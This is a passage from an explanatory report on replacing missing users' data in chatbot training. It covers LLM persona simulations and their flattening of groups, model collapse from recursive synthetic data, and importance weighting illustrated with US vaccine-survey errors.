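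For all 11 groups that people had also rated, ChatGPT's average rating was within one standard deviation of the human average, and it ranked the groups in roughly the same order as people did. But one standard deviation is a wide margin, around 20 points for some of these ratings.

ChatGPT's answers also varied too little. The gap between a partisan's ratings of the two parties had a standard deviation of 31.4 points among people and 16.1 among the personas. A researcher who used ChatGPT's figures to plan a survey would conclude that 16 partisans were enough to detect a change in polarisation since 2012, when 129 were needed.

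ChatGPT was worse at reproducing the relationships between people's characteristics and their ratings. Bisbee and colleagues estimated how each characteristic related to each rating, holding the other characteristics constant. In the ChatGPT data, 48% of these estimates differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those (about 15% of all the estimates) had the opposite sign.

ChatGPT did best when the persona description nearly gave the answer. Leaving out a person's politics greatly increased errors in ratings of parties and ideological groups, but hardly affected errors in ratings of racial groups. The results also depended on when the model was queried. After OpenAI updated the model in June 2023, a group that a persona had rated at 10 in April received an average rating of about 27 in July.

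An earlier study by Argyle and colleagues was more encouraging. It found correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between GPT-3's answers and people's, according to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026). But a correlation can stay high even if the model's answers are all shifted in the same direction or squeezed towards the middle.

Newer models still have this problem. In 2025, the polling company Verasight found that models missed real figures for Donald Trump's approval and voting intentions by 4 to 23 percentage points (quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling*, 2025). The error averaged about 8 points for the main demographic groups and was 30 points for Pacific Islanders. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. But *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with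 a different US survey and also found that they were weak on subgroups and severely sensitive to prompt wording.

### How matching averages mislead a reward model

A reward model learns from how often people prefer one answer to another, which depends on the spread of their opinions as well as the average. Suppose a group's members rate answer A at 60 on average and answer B at 55 (these numbers are invented), and the difference between a member's two ratings has a standard deviation of 30 points. If the differences follow a bell curve, 57% of members prefer A.

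Suppose a language model playing the group produces the same two averages with half the spread, roughly as ChatGPT did for partisans. Then 63% of its personas prefer A. The Bradley-Terry formula now gives A a lead of 0.53 over B instead of 0.27, so the reward model learns a preference twice as strong as the real one. With no spread, every persona would prefer A, and training would keep pushing the two scores further apart.

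Wrong relationships between personas' traits and preferences cause a different problem. Suppose older people ask more about pensions and prefer short answers, but the older personas prefer long ones. The reward model could then learn to favour long answers about pensions, even if the average preference for length across all prompts is right.

### Groups described from outside

Bisbee's personas gave numerical answers, whereas Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared people's and models' written answers in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, while others imitated a member of a group they did not belong to. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered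 each question 100 times as a member of each group.

The researchers used six measures of similarity to check whether each model's answers were closer to those of real members or to the outsiders' imitations. With four models, this made 24 comparisons per question. On the question of what it is like to belong to the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, they were closer to the outsiders' in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people but only 15 of 48 for White people. When GPT-4 was told to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about being unable to see the crowds at the border.

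Wang and colleagues think this happens because online text rarely states who wrote it. A phrase such as "a Black woman" is more likely to appear in text about Black women than to identify the author. When they replaced the label with a name common in the group, the answers for Black men and women usually moved closer to those of real members of those groups. Names made less difference for White people, and they can't indicate a disability or a profession.

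The models' answers also varied less than those of real group members on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, while real participants also mentioned disagreements over who counts as non-binary. Making GPT-4's output more random didn't solve this, because the text became incoherent before it became as varied in meaning as people's answers.

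The paper attributes the flattening to training that rewards the most likely text. That explanation is doubtful on its own, because a model trained only to predict text does best by matching real proportions. If 30% of a group hold a view, the model should express it about 30% of the time. The later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot may matter more, and all four models had been through some version of it.

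Language models did not misportray groups when judging whether a message was toxic or rewriting a text more positively, because a person's identity made little difference to the answers. Choosing between two chatbot answers is probably more like these tasks than like describing life as a member of a group. Personas may therefore do less harm to preference labels than to opinion surveys, but if identity matters so little, they would also add little to the labels.

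### Two-hour interviews

A persona of a few words leaves out most of what distinguishes one person from similar people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used people's own accounts of themselves instead. An AI voice interviewer talked to each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants also took the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality test, and played five economic games for money. They repeated these two weeks later.

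In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 receives some of this material about a person and predicts her answers to survey questions not included in that material. The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions.

| Basis for the prediction | GSS answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
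| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Survey answers to other questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned model with demographics | 62.2% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographics were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Using the interview and survey answers together closed two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and how consistently people answered the same questions themselves, and fine-tuning closed almost four-fifths.

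Papers such as *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) still quote an older result from this project, that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The figure sounds better than it is because it is the simulations' accuracy divided by people's own consistency. With the current figures, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure.

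Interviews also reduced the flattening. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was 70% of the human figure when the model worked from demographics and 87% when it worked from interviews and surveys. Newer models do not necessarily preserve variation better, since Park and colleagues found little loss of it when the older GPT-4o worked from demographics.

A model can be more accurate if it flattens a group's disagreement. If 60% of a group prefer A and nothing else is known about them, predicting A for everyone is right 60% of the time. Predicting A for a random 60% and B for the rest reproduces the disagreement but is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. This happened in the economic games, where the fine-tuned model had the lowest average error of any simulation but predicted the same choice for nearly everyone.

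The interviews did not help Claude predict what people did in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's accounts of their lives seem to be much more useful for predicting their opinions than for predicting what they do with real money.

### What the missing users would have to provide

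The gains in Park's study came from data about the person being simulated. A model fine-tuned on other participants' answers reached just 62.2% when given only a person's demographics, so fine-tuning did not remove the need for that data. A developer can't simulate users this way if they have told it nothing about themselves.

Some people who refuse to share their conversations may still agree to an interview, because they can choose what to reveal. Park's participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. A shorter interview might be enough, since the predictions were still 67.1% accurate after the researchers removed 80% of each transcript. But all of Park's participants were willing to talk to an AI for two hours, so they may differ from people who refuse to share their conversations.

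If a missing user agrees to give two hours, the developer could ask her to compare answers. She would judge 24 to 40 pairs at the pace of the Berkeley students who checked Chatbot Arena's votes. Interviewing her to build a simulation is a better use of her time only if the developer needs many more labels from her than that and the simulation predicts her choices well.

Training on a group's own data has the same limitation. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models for individual countries, each trained on ratings from people who live there, so the method can't produce a reward model for a country whose users are all missing from the data.

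### Predicting which answer people prefer

PRISM, a public dataset from 2023, can be used to test predictions of which chatbot answer a person will choose. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. They then wrote their own prompts and rated up to four answers to each, drawn from 21 models.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used it to measure how much personal information improves on a baseline that ignores who the rater is. The baseline, a simple statistical model, scored answers by features such as length, formatting and relevance to the prompt, and by which chatbot wrote them. They trained it on some participants and tested it on others. It correctly ordered pairs of answers that a person had rated differently 65.8% of the time.

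| Change to the baseline | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add stated priorities, such as factuality or creativity | −0.23 |
| Add the person's own tastes, estimated from their other ratings | −0.02 |
| Add the person's liking for particular chatbots | +0.13 |
| Add requests for longer or shorter answers and similar feedback | +0.13 |
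| Use a more flexible statistical model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Adding demographics made the predictions slightly worse, presumably because the model picked up chance patterns that did not hold for new people. The written feedback was the only personal information that gave an improvement whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Improving the model of what people like in general helped more than eight times as much.

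The baseline predicted the choices of people whose ratings it had never used, which is encouraging for a developer missing data from some users. But these people were crowdworkers who had agreed to take part, and nobody knows whether it would do as well for people who opt out. The dataset also has few participants from most countries. The United States and the United Kingdom had samples of 300 people each, but differences between smaller national groups would be hard to detect.

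People's tastes differed in lasting ways. Longer answers got higher ratings on average, but the strength of this preference varied a lot between people. If that strength follows a bell curve across participants, the estimates in Chen and colleagues imply that about 9% preferred shorter answers, other things being equal. The median participant had only six conversations, which was too few to identify these people reliably. The median answer was only 57 words long, so the preference for longer answers doesn't mean that people want essay-length ones.

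### A model playing the raters

Chen's test added demographics to a statistical model, whereas Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had GPT-4o answer as individual participants. They brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to talk to four chatbots at once and rank them. Two of the chatbots had been trained on PRISM ratings, one on everyone's ratings pooled and the other with an adjustment for each person. GPT-4o then received each participant's demographics, values and description of what they wanted from AI, read the same four conversations, and ranked them as that person.

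Across all participants, GPT-4o's estimates of the four chatbots' popularity had a 0.99 correlation with the human results, though it reversed the top two, which were nearly tied among people. It was much less accurate for individuals, identifying a person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own rankings and ratings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time.

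Random guessing is too easy a baseline, because some chatbots were more popular than others. The odds Kirk and colleagues report imply that always naming the most popular chatbot would have been right about a third of the time. GPT-4o did better, but it had read each person's reactions in the conversations as well as their profile, so its accuracy can't be attributed to the profile alone. When GPT-4o played the participant in its own conversations and then ranked the chatbots, its accuracy fell to 32.3%, no better than always naming the most popular one.

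GPT-4o was also biased by the order of the conversations. The order was random, but GPT-4o ranked the first conversation best 33.8% of the time and the last one best 15.0% of the time. A developer can reduce this bias by repeating each judgment with the conversations in different orders.

The human results suggest that people's tastes overlap considerably. Participants rated the chatbot personalized to them only 1.5 points higher, out of 100, than the one trained on everyone's ratings. However, those ratings apparently included the returning participants' own earlier ones, so this part of the study doesn't show how well the shared chatbot would serve people who hadn't contributed any.

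A study that uses PRISM may test simulated preferences rather than real ones. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes about 110,000 labels that GPT-4o produced while role-playing PRISM participants. Accuracy on those labels measures how well a method predicts GPT-4o's imitation of those participants.

### Why interviews help in one study and not in another

Personal information raised accuracy by 13 points in Park's study and by 0.13 points in Chen's. Demographics helped little in either study, adding about one point in Park's and nothing in Chen's. The studies differ in how much else the researchers knew about each person. Park's used a two-hour interview and a long survey, which contain far more information than the six short conversations used in Chen's.

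But the amount of information can't explain everything, because the same interviews did not improve predictions of the economic games. The information's relevance to what is being predicted also matters. By Park's estimate, the interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to four in ten. Someone who talks about her church reveals a lot about her religious attitudes, but little about whether she would prefer a chatbot's answer as a table or a paragraph. Park and colleagues did not test choices between chatbot answers, so an interview about how someone uses chatbots might still predict those choices well.

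Chen's results suggest what to ask in such an interview. A participant's general priorities did not predict how much she rewarded length, but her requests for longer or shorter answers in earlier conversations did. A developer could use a settings page to ask the hospital administrator which she prefers, without reading any of her chats. The average gain of 0.13 points may understate the value of knowing this preference, because the researchers' software found requests for shorter answers from only 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%, and it missed most indirect requests. Asking everyone directly would supply the missing preferences.

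## Rare users lost when models train on synthetic data

A language model that imitates members of a group tends to leave out the group's less common views. If a developer trains a new model on that output and then uses it to generate more training data, more of those views can disappear with each round. Rare requests and habits can disappear in the same way, even without personas or added privacy noise.

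### How a rare group disappears

Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of a chatbot's users, and a generator that imitates all users perfectly writes 1,000 requests. Each request has a 99.9% chance of imitating someone outside the group, so the chance that all 1,000 miss the group is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37, or 37%

A batch of 3,000 would miss the group only 5% of the time, and synthetic text is cheap, so a developer can solve this by generating more. If batches stay at 1,000, the risk grows as each new generator trains on the previous one's output. Suppose a second perfect generator learns only from the first 1,000 requests and writes 1,000 more, a third learns only from those, and so on. The chance that the group has vanished is about 53% after two rounds and 73% after five. Once gone, the group can't come back, because later generators have no example of it.

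Generators also favour likely outputs. A language model picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature changes them. It raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 make common choices more common. Suppose 10% of users give up after a bad answer and 90% rephrase the question. At a temperature of 0.7, the simulated share who give up is

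0.1^(1/0.7) / (0.1^(1/0.7) + 0.9^(1/0.7)) = 0.0373 / (0.0373 + 0.8603) ≈ 4.2%

If the next model learns this share exactly and also writes at 0.7, the share becomes

0.0415^(1/0.7) / (0.0415^(1/0.7) + 0.9585^(1/0.7)) = 0.0106 / (0.0106 + 0.9412) ≈ 1.1%

Generating more text doesn't help, because a million conversations would contain the same 4.2%. A temperature of 1 avoids this loss. The example treats giving up as a single choice, but a real model applies the temperature to every word, so the loss in a real dataset could be larger or smaller. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that methods of picking words such as beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence, would also over-represent common text even if the model were perfect.

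Developers also filter out synthetic text that looks wrong, and an unusual request can look like a mistake. If a hypothetical filter kept 80% of common requests but only 40% of unusual ones, unusual requests would fall from 10% of the data to 5.3% after one round and 2.7% after two.

### The model collapse experiments

Researchers call the damage from repeated training on synthetic data "model collapse". The best-known experiment is by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. For each 64-token passage, the model then generated the next 64 tokens, which produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of OPT-125m on that dataset, used it to generate another, and continued to the ninth generation.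 They ran the experiment five times.

Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. The model trained on real text had a perplexity of 34 on real test passages. When later generations of the model were trained without any real text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, perplexity rose only slightly.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the rare cases in the tails of its data, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data. In their experiment, the generated text shifted towards passages that the original model was likely to produce, but later generations also generated some text that it would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits in different colours.

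The experiment is old and used a tiny model. The researchers also generated text with beam search, so some of the shift towards likely text may come from the decoding method rather than from information lost in training. They measured how predictable the text was but did not track particular rare subjects across generations of models.

In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 216,307 radiology reports, then trained four generations on synthetic reports alone. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample they checked, while common findings such as pneumonia remained. The vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200.

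Common measures of variety could miss the damage. When He and colleagues repeated the test with a larger model and notes on glaucoma patients, the vocabulary more than tripled because the model added irrelevant words. But the terms doctors use to tell types of glaucoma apart became 78.5% less frequent.

### What a missing tail costs

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, worked out how much a missing tail limits learning. They rank the items to be learned from most to least common and assume that the frequency of the item at rank i is proportional to i^−β, with β greater than 1. Word frequencies roughly follow this rule. In their simplest model, a learner gets an item right if it has seen it at least once, so its error is the share of real cases that involve items it has never seen.

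Suppose a generator produces only the k most common items. After T synthetic examples, leaving out constant factors, the error is about

T^−(1 − 1/β) + k^−(β − 1)

Adding synthetic examples shrinks the T term of the error but leaves the k term unchanged. The generator loses the tail even if nobody cuts it off on purpose, because its T₀ real training examples contain only about T₀^(1/β) different items. With β at 1.5 and 100,000 real examples, that is roughly 2,200 items. A million synthetic examples then give an error of 0.010 + 0.022 = 0.032, compared with 0.010 for a million real ones. Even a billion synthetic examples give 0.023. If each new generator learns only from the previous one's output, every generation adds another 0.022.

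A low temperature thins the tail instead of cutting it off. It raises the exponent from β to β/τ, where τ is the temperature, so at 0.7 the exponent goes from 1.5 to about 2.1. By the paper's formula, halving the error then takes about 20 times as much data instead of 8 times. (The paper describes a thinner tail as having a smaller exponent, but its formula gives slower learning only if the exponent is larger.)

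Adding real data can undo the damage: if a share π of the examples is real, the error starts falling again once T exceeds about k^β/π. In the example above, with 2% real data, that happens at around 5 million examples. Until then, the real data seems to have almost no effect. Dohmatob and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and found that mixing in 2% of the original text greatly reduced the damage.

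The full recovery applies only when each question has one right answer. When several answers are possible, the synthetic examples keep pulling the model towards the wrong proportions of each, so some error remains. Preferences are like this, since two hospital administrators can want different replies to the same request.

### Adding to real data instead of replacing it

Shumailov's main experiment used no real data after the first round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that developers are more likely to keep the real data and add to it. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The error on test stories rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new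 stories were added to all the earlier ones.

They proved a similar result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. With replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the i-th batch makes up about 1/i of the data, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks as 1/i². The total error stays bounded because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64).

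To get this protection, the developer has to keep all the original data and train each new model on the whole collection. When the researchers instead replaced the old stories with ever larger, purely synthetic sets, performance still got worse, though more slowly.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories, so the language experiment shows that accumulation preserves the starting dataset, but not that it preserves human variety.

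Accumulation may not preserve all the features of the starting dataset either. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image generators on photos of faces. With accumulation, the generated faces still differed in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. Accumulation also keeps the real examples, but their share of the data shrinks as synthetic examples are added. If 100 of 10,000 real requests come from one group, and nine synthetic batches of 10,000 requests each contain none, the group's share falls from 1% to 0.1%.

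An average score barely changes when a model gets worse for rare users. If a model always fails a group that makes up 0.1% of users, its overall failure rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in the research. They argue that scientists often disagree because one measures the average error while another looks at the tail, the rare cases in the data. They expect no catastrophic decline in average performance, since developers keep their real data and improve its quality. But they expect models to lose some of the tail, and say that nobody knows how much or how quickly.

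### How much synthetic data to mix in

Newer experiments have compared mixtures of real and synthetic text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that about 30% synthetic text worked best when a model had made it by rephrasing web pages into cleaner prose. For textbook-style text, the best share was often under 5% in the smaller tests. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tested shares from 10% to 90%, and all of them had a higher average score across several benchmarks than ordinary web text.

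These results and a theoretical one summarised in *Context Collapse* (2026), that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving, can both be true. The theory concerns a training set that keeps growing, whereas the 2026 mixing experiment fixed its training set at 21 billion tokens. The mixing studies' main measures were average prediction error and average benchmark score, and neither shows what happened to rare users.

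Rephrasing is also a favourable case for synthetic data, because each synthetic page starts from a real one. A developer can't rephrase requests it has never seen.

### Checking synthetic data against the wrong people

A developer can have people or a better model check synthetic data before training on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows, in theory and in a test with handwritten digits, that an outside checker can prevent collapse and improve the model at first. But over many rounds of training, the model drifts towards the checker's own judgments. Unless the checker is perfect, the early gains level off and may reverse.

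The checker is a particular problem when some users are missing. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied organisations such as hospitals that check synthetic data against their own records, which cover only part of the population. Keeping the examples closest to those records removes realistic examples of everyone else. The researchers proved that, in a model based on bell curves, repeating this selection shrinks variety towards zero even if the developer keeps all its real data. Filtering can therefore cancel the protection that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found.

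A chatbot developer could easily make this mistake by scoring synthetic requests on how closely they resemble the logs of consenting users. A realistic request about filling hospital night shifts would score badly if few consenting users work in hospitals. Qiao and colleagues suggest that several organisations build a shared reference without exchanging their raw records. In their experiments, this kept more variety, but the reference reflects only the organisations that take part.

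### Asking several models

Jiang and colleagues argued in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that using several generators would restore little of the variety that one generator loses, because different models give similar answers to open-ended requests. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

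Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and found a different pattern. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Weavers appeared in only 13.6%, fewer than sculptors (18.4%) or pickpockets (16.4%), and many rarer comparisons, such as glaciers and candles, also appeared. The answers were heavily concentrated but had a tail, much of which came from five models that often offered several metaphors to choose from. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used a river.

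Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection was that Jiang and colleagues had not compared the models with people. Answers to the same prompt are bound to resemble one another because they share a subject and a format. Even answers with different ideas exceeded the original paper's similarity threshold 20% to 32% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded only that the published evidence had not settled whether models are as varied as people.

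*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares answers from 23 models with answers from people, across 13 languages. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning, answers to the same prompt scored 0.857 when they came from one model, 0.750 when they came from different models and 0.657 when they came from different people. Switching models therefore recovers some variety, but less than asking several people would. The human figure is based on only about three authors per prompt.

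*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that since 2024, on three representative measures, each model's answers have become more alike, while different models' answers have become less alike. A developer that relies on one model may therefore lose more variety than before, and gain more by adding a second. But models can differ in style, such as in the metaphors they use, and still all leave out the same rare users, such as part-time nurses.

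### A group with no real examples

Accumulating real data protects only the groups that are in it. If the logs contain no requests from hospital administrators, keeping them or mixing in more of them won't add any. The generator can still produce a request about a staff rota, because its own training data included text about rotas. But the developer has no real requests from which to learn how often administrators ask about rotas, how messy their spreadsheets are or what they leave unsaid.

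Developers can use **targeted prompts** to request what the data lacks, such as a rota that includes part-time staff. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more varied. In *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?* (2026), synthetic images of children with rare diseases were as useful for training as real photos for some recognition models. One model correctly identified 13.3% of cases after training on synthetic images and 9.9% after training on real ones, but another identified 11.5% with synthetic images and 15.9% with real ones. Success with one model may therefore not carry over to another.

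A developer could check targeted prompts with the missing-mass rate from *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026), which adds up the real-data shares of all categories missing from the synthetic data. A hospital could again calculate the real shares itself and send back only the percentages. If 3% of real requests concern rotas and 1% concern ward closures, and the synthetic data has neither, the rate is 4%. The measure is crude because a single bad rota request is enough for rotas to count as covered, so hospital staff would also have to judge whether the synthetic requests resemble their own.

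**Quotas** set a minimum number of examples for each kind of request, so rare kinds are not left to chance. They don't guarantee variety, since 500 rota requests could all be versions of one problem. The developer can check for this with the effective number of ideas, a measure that Schaeffer and colleagues used for metaphors. It is the exponential of the entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a set is spread. If the 500 requests divide equally among three problems, the score is 3. Quotas also change the proportions of the dataset, so it no longer shows how common each kind of request is.

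**Outside data**, such as purchased tasks or licensed records, adds real examples that the developer can keep through later rounds. In the theory of Dohmatob and colleagues, real data restores normal learning if it begins just where the generator's coverage ends. Buying only the rarest cases does not help in their model, because it leaves a gap of moderately rare ones. A developer with plenty of ordinary office requests might therefore do better to buy common hospital tasks than the rarest emergencies.

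As with Spirit's archive, the best check is to train one model with the outside data and one without, then test both on new requests from the missing users. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) similarly concludes from experiments with images that developers must test synthetically trained models rigorously on real data. The developer would have to recruit these users deliberately. Estimating a failure rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 requests, and if the group sends 0.1% of all requests, a random sample would need about 100,000 to include that many from the group.

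### Rare text and rare preferences

The collapse experiments showed a loss of rare text and images, but they did not test whether people with unusual preferences found later models worse. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) comes closer, because it measured differences between demographic groups in models trained repeatedly on synthetic biographies. The gaps grew even while the models' perplexity improved. But the paper measured bias, not which answers members of each group would choose.

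Rare requests and rare preferences don't always disappear together. The administrator's request about night shifts could vanish while her preference for short answers survives, because many other people share it. Someone with a very unusual taste may also make ordinary requests, such as shortening an email. Those requests would remain in the synthetic data, and only the kind of answer that person wanted would be missing.

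Theory suggests that preferences will disappear too. Suppose 70% of users prefer a long answer and 30% a short one, and the developer trains only on whichever answer a reward model scores higher. Every answer in the training data will be long. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves more generally that repeated selection raises the average score while reducing the variation in scores to zero, although reusing real data at each step makes the process stable.

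People's tastes may also adapt to what they are shown. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) modelled users who gradually come to like what the model produces. When training used only synthetic examples that users had selected, whichever option had an early advantage eventually took over. Adding enough outside reference data prevented this, but the outcome then depended partly on which data the developer chose. Reference data drawn only from consenting users would favour their tastes.

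A developer could test for this by saving a model from before the synthetic rounds and asking people known to prefer short answers to compare its replies with a later model's, without knowing which is which. Using both ordinary and rare requests would show whether the later model had become worse at handling rare requests, at matching these people's tastes, or both.

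## Importance weighting: the formula and the vaccine surveys

Importance weighting uses only the consenting users' data, while the other substitutes add material such as contractors' judgments, purchased files or invented requests. The developer counts some of the consenting users' data more heavily, so that the mix of users resembles the mix among everyone who uses the chatbot. The method costs little, and every request and preference comes from a real user who agreed to share it.

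### The weight as a ratio of shares

A group's importance weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the usable data. If students make up 20% of users but only 10% of the data, each student's data gets a weight of 2. Multiplying a group's share of the data by its weight gives its share of the population, so each group affects the average in proportion to its actual size.

The weight also has a simple link to consent. Suppose a chatbot has N users, of whom n consent, and that group g has N_g users, of whom n_g consent. Then

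w_g = (N_g / N) / (n_g / n) = (n / N) / (n_g / N_g)

The last expression is the overall consent rate divided by the group's consent rate. The overall rate is the same for everyone, so the weight is proportional to one over the group's consent rate. If one lawyer in 50 consents, each lawyer who consents represents 50 lawyers.

A chatbot developer knows the training setting on every account, so it can calculate the consent rate for each country or subscription plan, whereas a polling company has to estimate how likely each kind of person was to reply. But the developer rarely knows a user's profession unless it asks.

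### An example with lawyers and hobbyists

In this invented example, a chatbot has equal numbers of hobbyists and lawyers, but the lawyers consent far less often.

| Group | All users | Users in the logs | Consent rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 5,000 | 900 | 18% | 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 |
| Lawyers | 5,000 | 100 | 2% | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 |

Suppose 80% of the hobbyists and 40% of the lawyers in the logs prefer a long answer to a short one. The unweighted figure is 76%. With weights, both groups count equally and the figure is 60%, which is correct if the lawyers in the logs are typical of all lawyers.

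To train a reward model this way, the developer can multiply the loss on each preference label by the weight of the user who supplied it, or sample each lawyer's labels nine times as often as each hobbyist's.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because half of it now rests on 100 people. Survey statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision:

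effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = n / (1 + CV²)

CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the 1,000 weighted records are about as informative as 360 unweighted ones. The standard error rises from about 1.4 percentage points to 2.5, a small increase compared with the 16-point error that weighting removes.

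Adding data from the overrepresented group barely helps. Doubling the hobbyists to 1,800 raises the effective sample size only to about 380, while doubling the lawyers to 200 raises it to about 650. With only 100 lawyers, the effective sample size can't exceed 400, no matter how many hobbyists are added.

### When the weights mislead

The developer gets the 60% figure by assuming that the lawyers who consented resemble those who did not. If only 20% of the lawyers who withheld their data prefer the long answer, the true figure for all users is about 50%. The weighted estimate is then 10 points too high, which is still closer than the unweighted estimate, at 26 points too high. But if 95% of those lawyers prefer the long answer, the true figure is about 87%, and weighting increases the error: the unweighted estimate is 11 points too low and the weighted one 27 points too low. The developer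 cannot tell from the logs which case it faces.

If the logs contain no lawyers, the formula divides by zero. The same lack of overlap arises when a company excludes a whole country, and no choice of weights can fix it.

### A test with a known answer

Researchers can rarely measure the error in a weighted estimate, because they usually don't know the true value. Covid vaccination in the United States in 2021 was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted doses while several surveys asked people whether they had received a vaccine. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared three of these surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose.

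| Survey | Typical size | Main characteristics used for weighting | Error in May 2021, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | Age, gender, race, education, region, income and, in some waves, party | 4.2 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | Age, sex, race, education, state, household size | 14 |
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 per week | Age, gender, state | 17 |

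Late reports may have made the CDC's count slightly wrong. If it was off by up to 5%, the surveys' errors could have been 1 to 7 points, 11 to 17 points and 14 to 20 points respectively. The order stays the same, with the smallest survey closest to the CDC's count.

Some of Delphi–Facebook's error came from leaving education and race out of its published weights. In one week of March, people with no education beyond high school made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of US adults. These people were less likely to be vaccinated, so having too few of them pushed the estimate up.

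The Census Bureau did weight by education. People with no education beyond high school made up 14% of its raw sample, and weighting raised their share to the correct 39%, so each of them counted nearly three times on average. The Bureau also corrected for race, but its survey still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May. Within these groups, people who answered the survey were presumably more likely to be vaccinated than people who did not, as in the example of lawyers who withheld their data. Bradley and colleagues suspected that political views and living in a rural area both contributed, but neither large survey asked about party.

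Both large surveys were also unable to reach some people at all. Delphi–Facebook invited only active Facebook users, and the Census Bureau had an email address or phone number for about 81% of the households on its list. Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to people who had neither. In one wave, 21 respondents came from this offline group, and removing them would have raised the estimate by half a percentage point.

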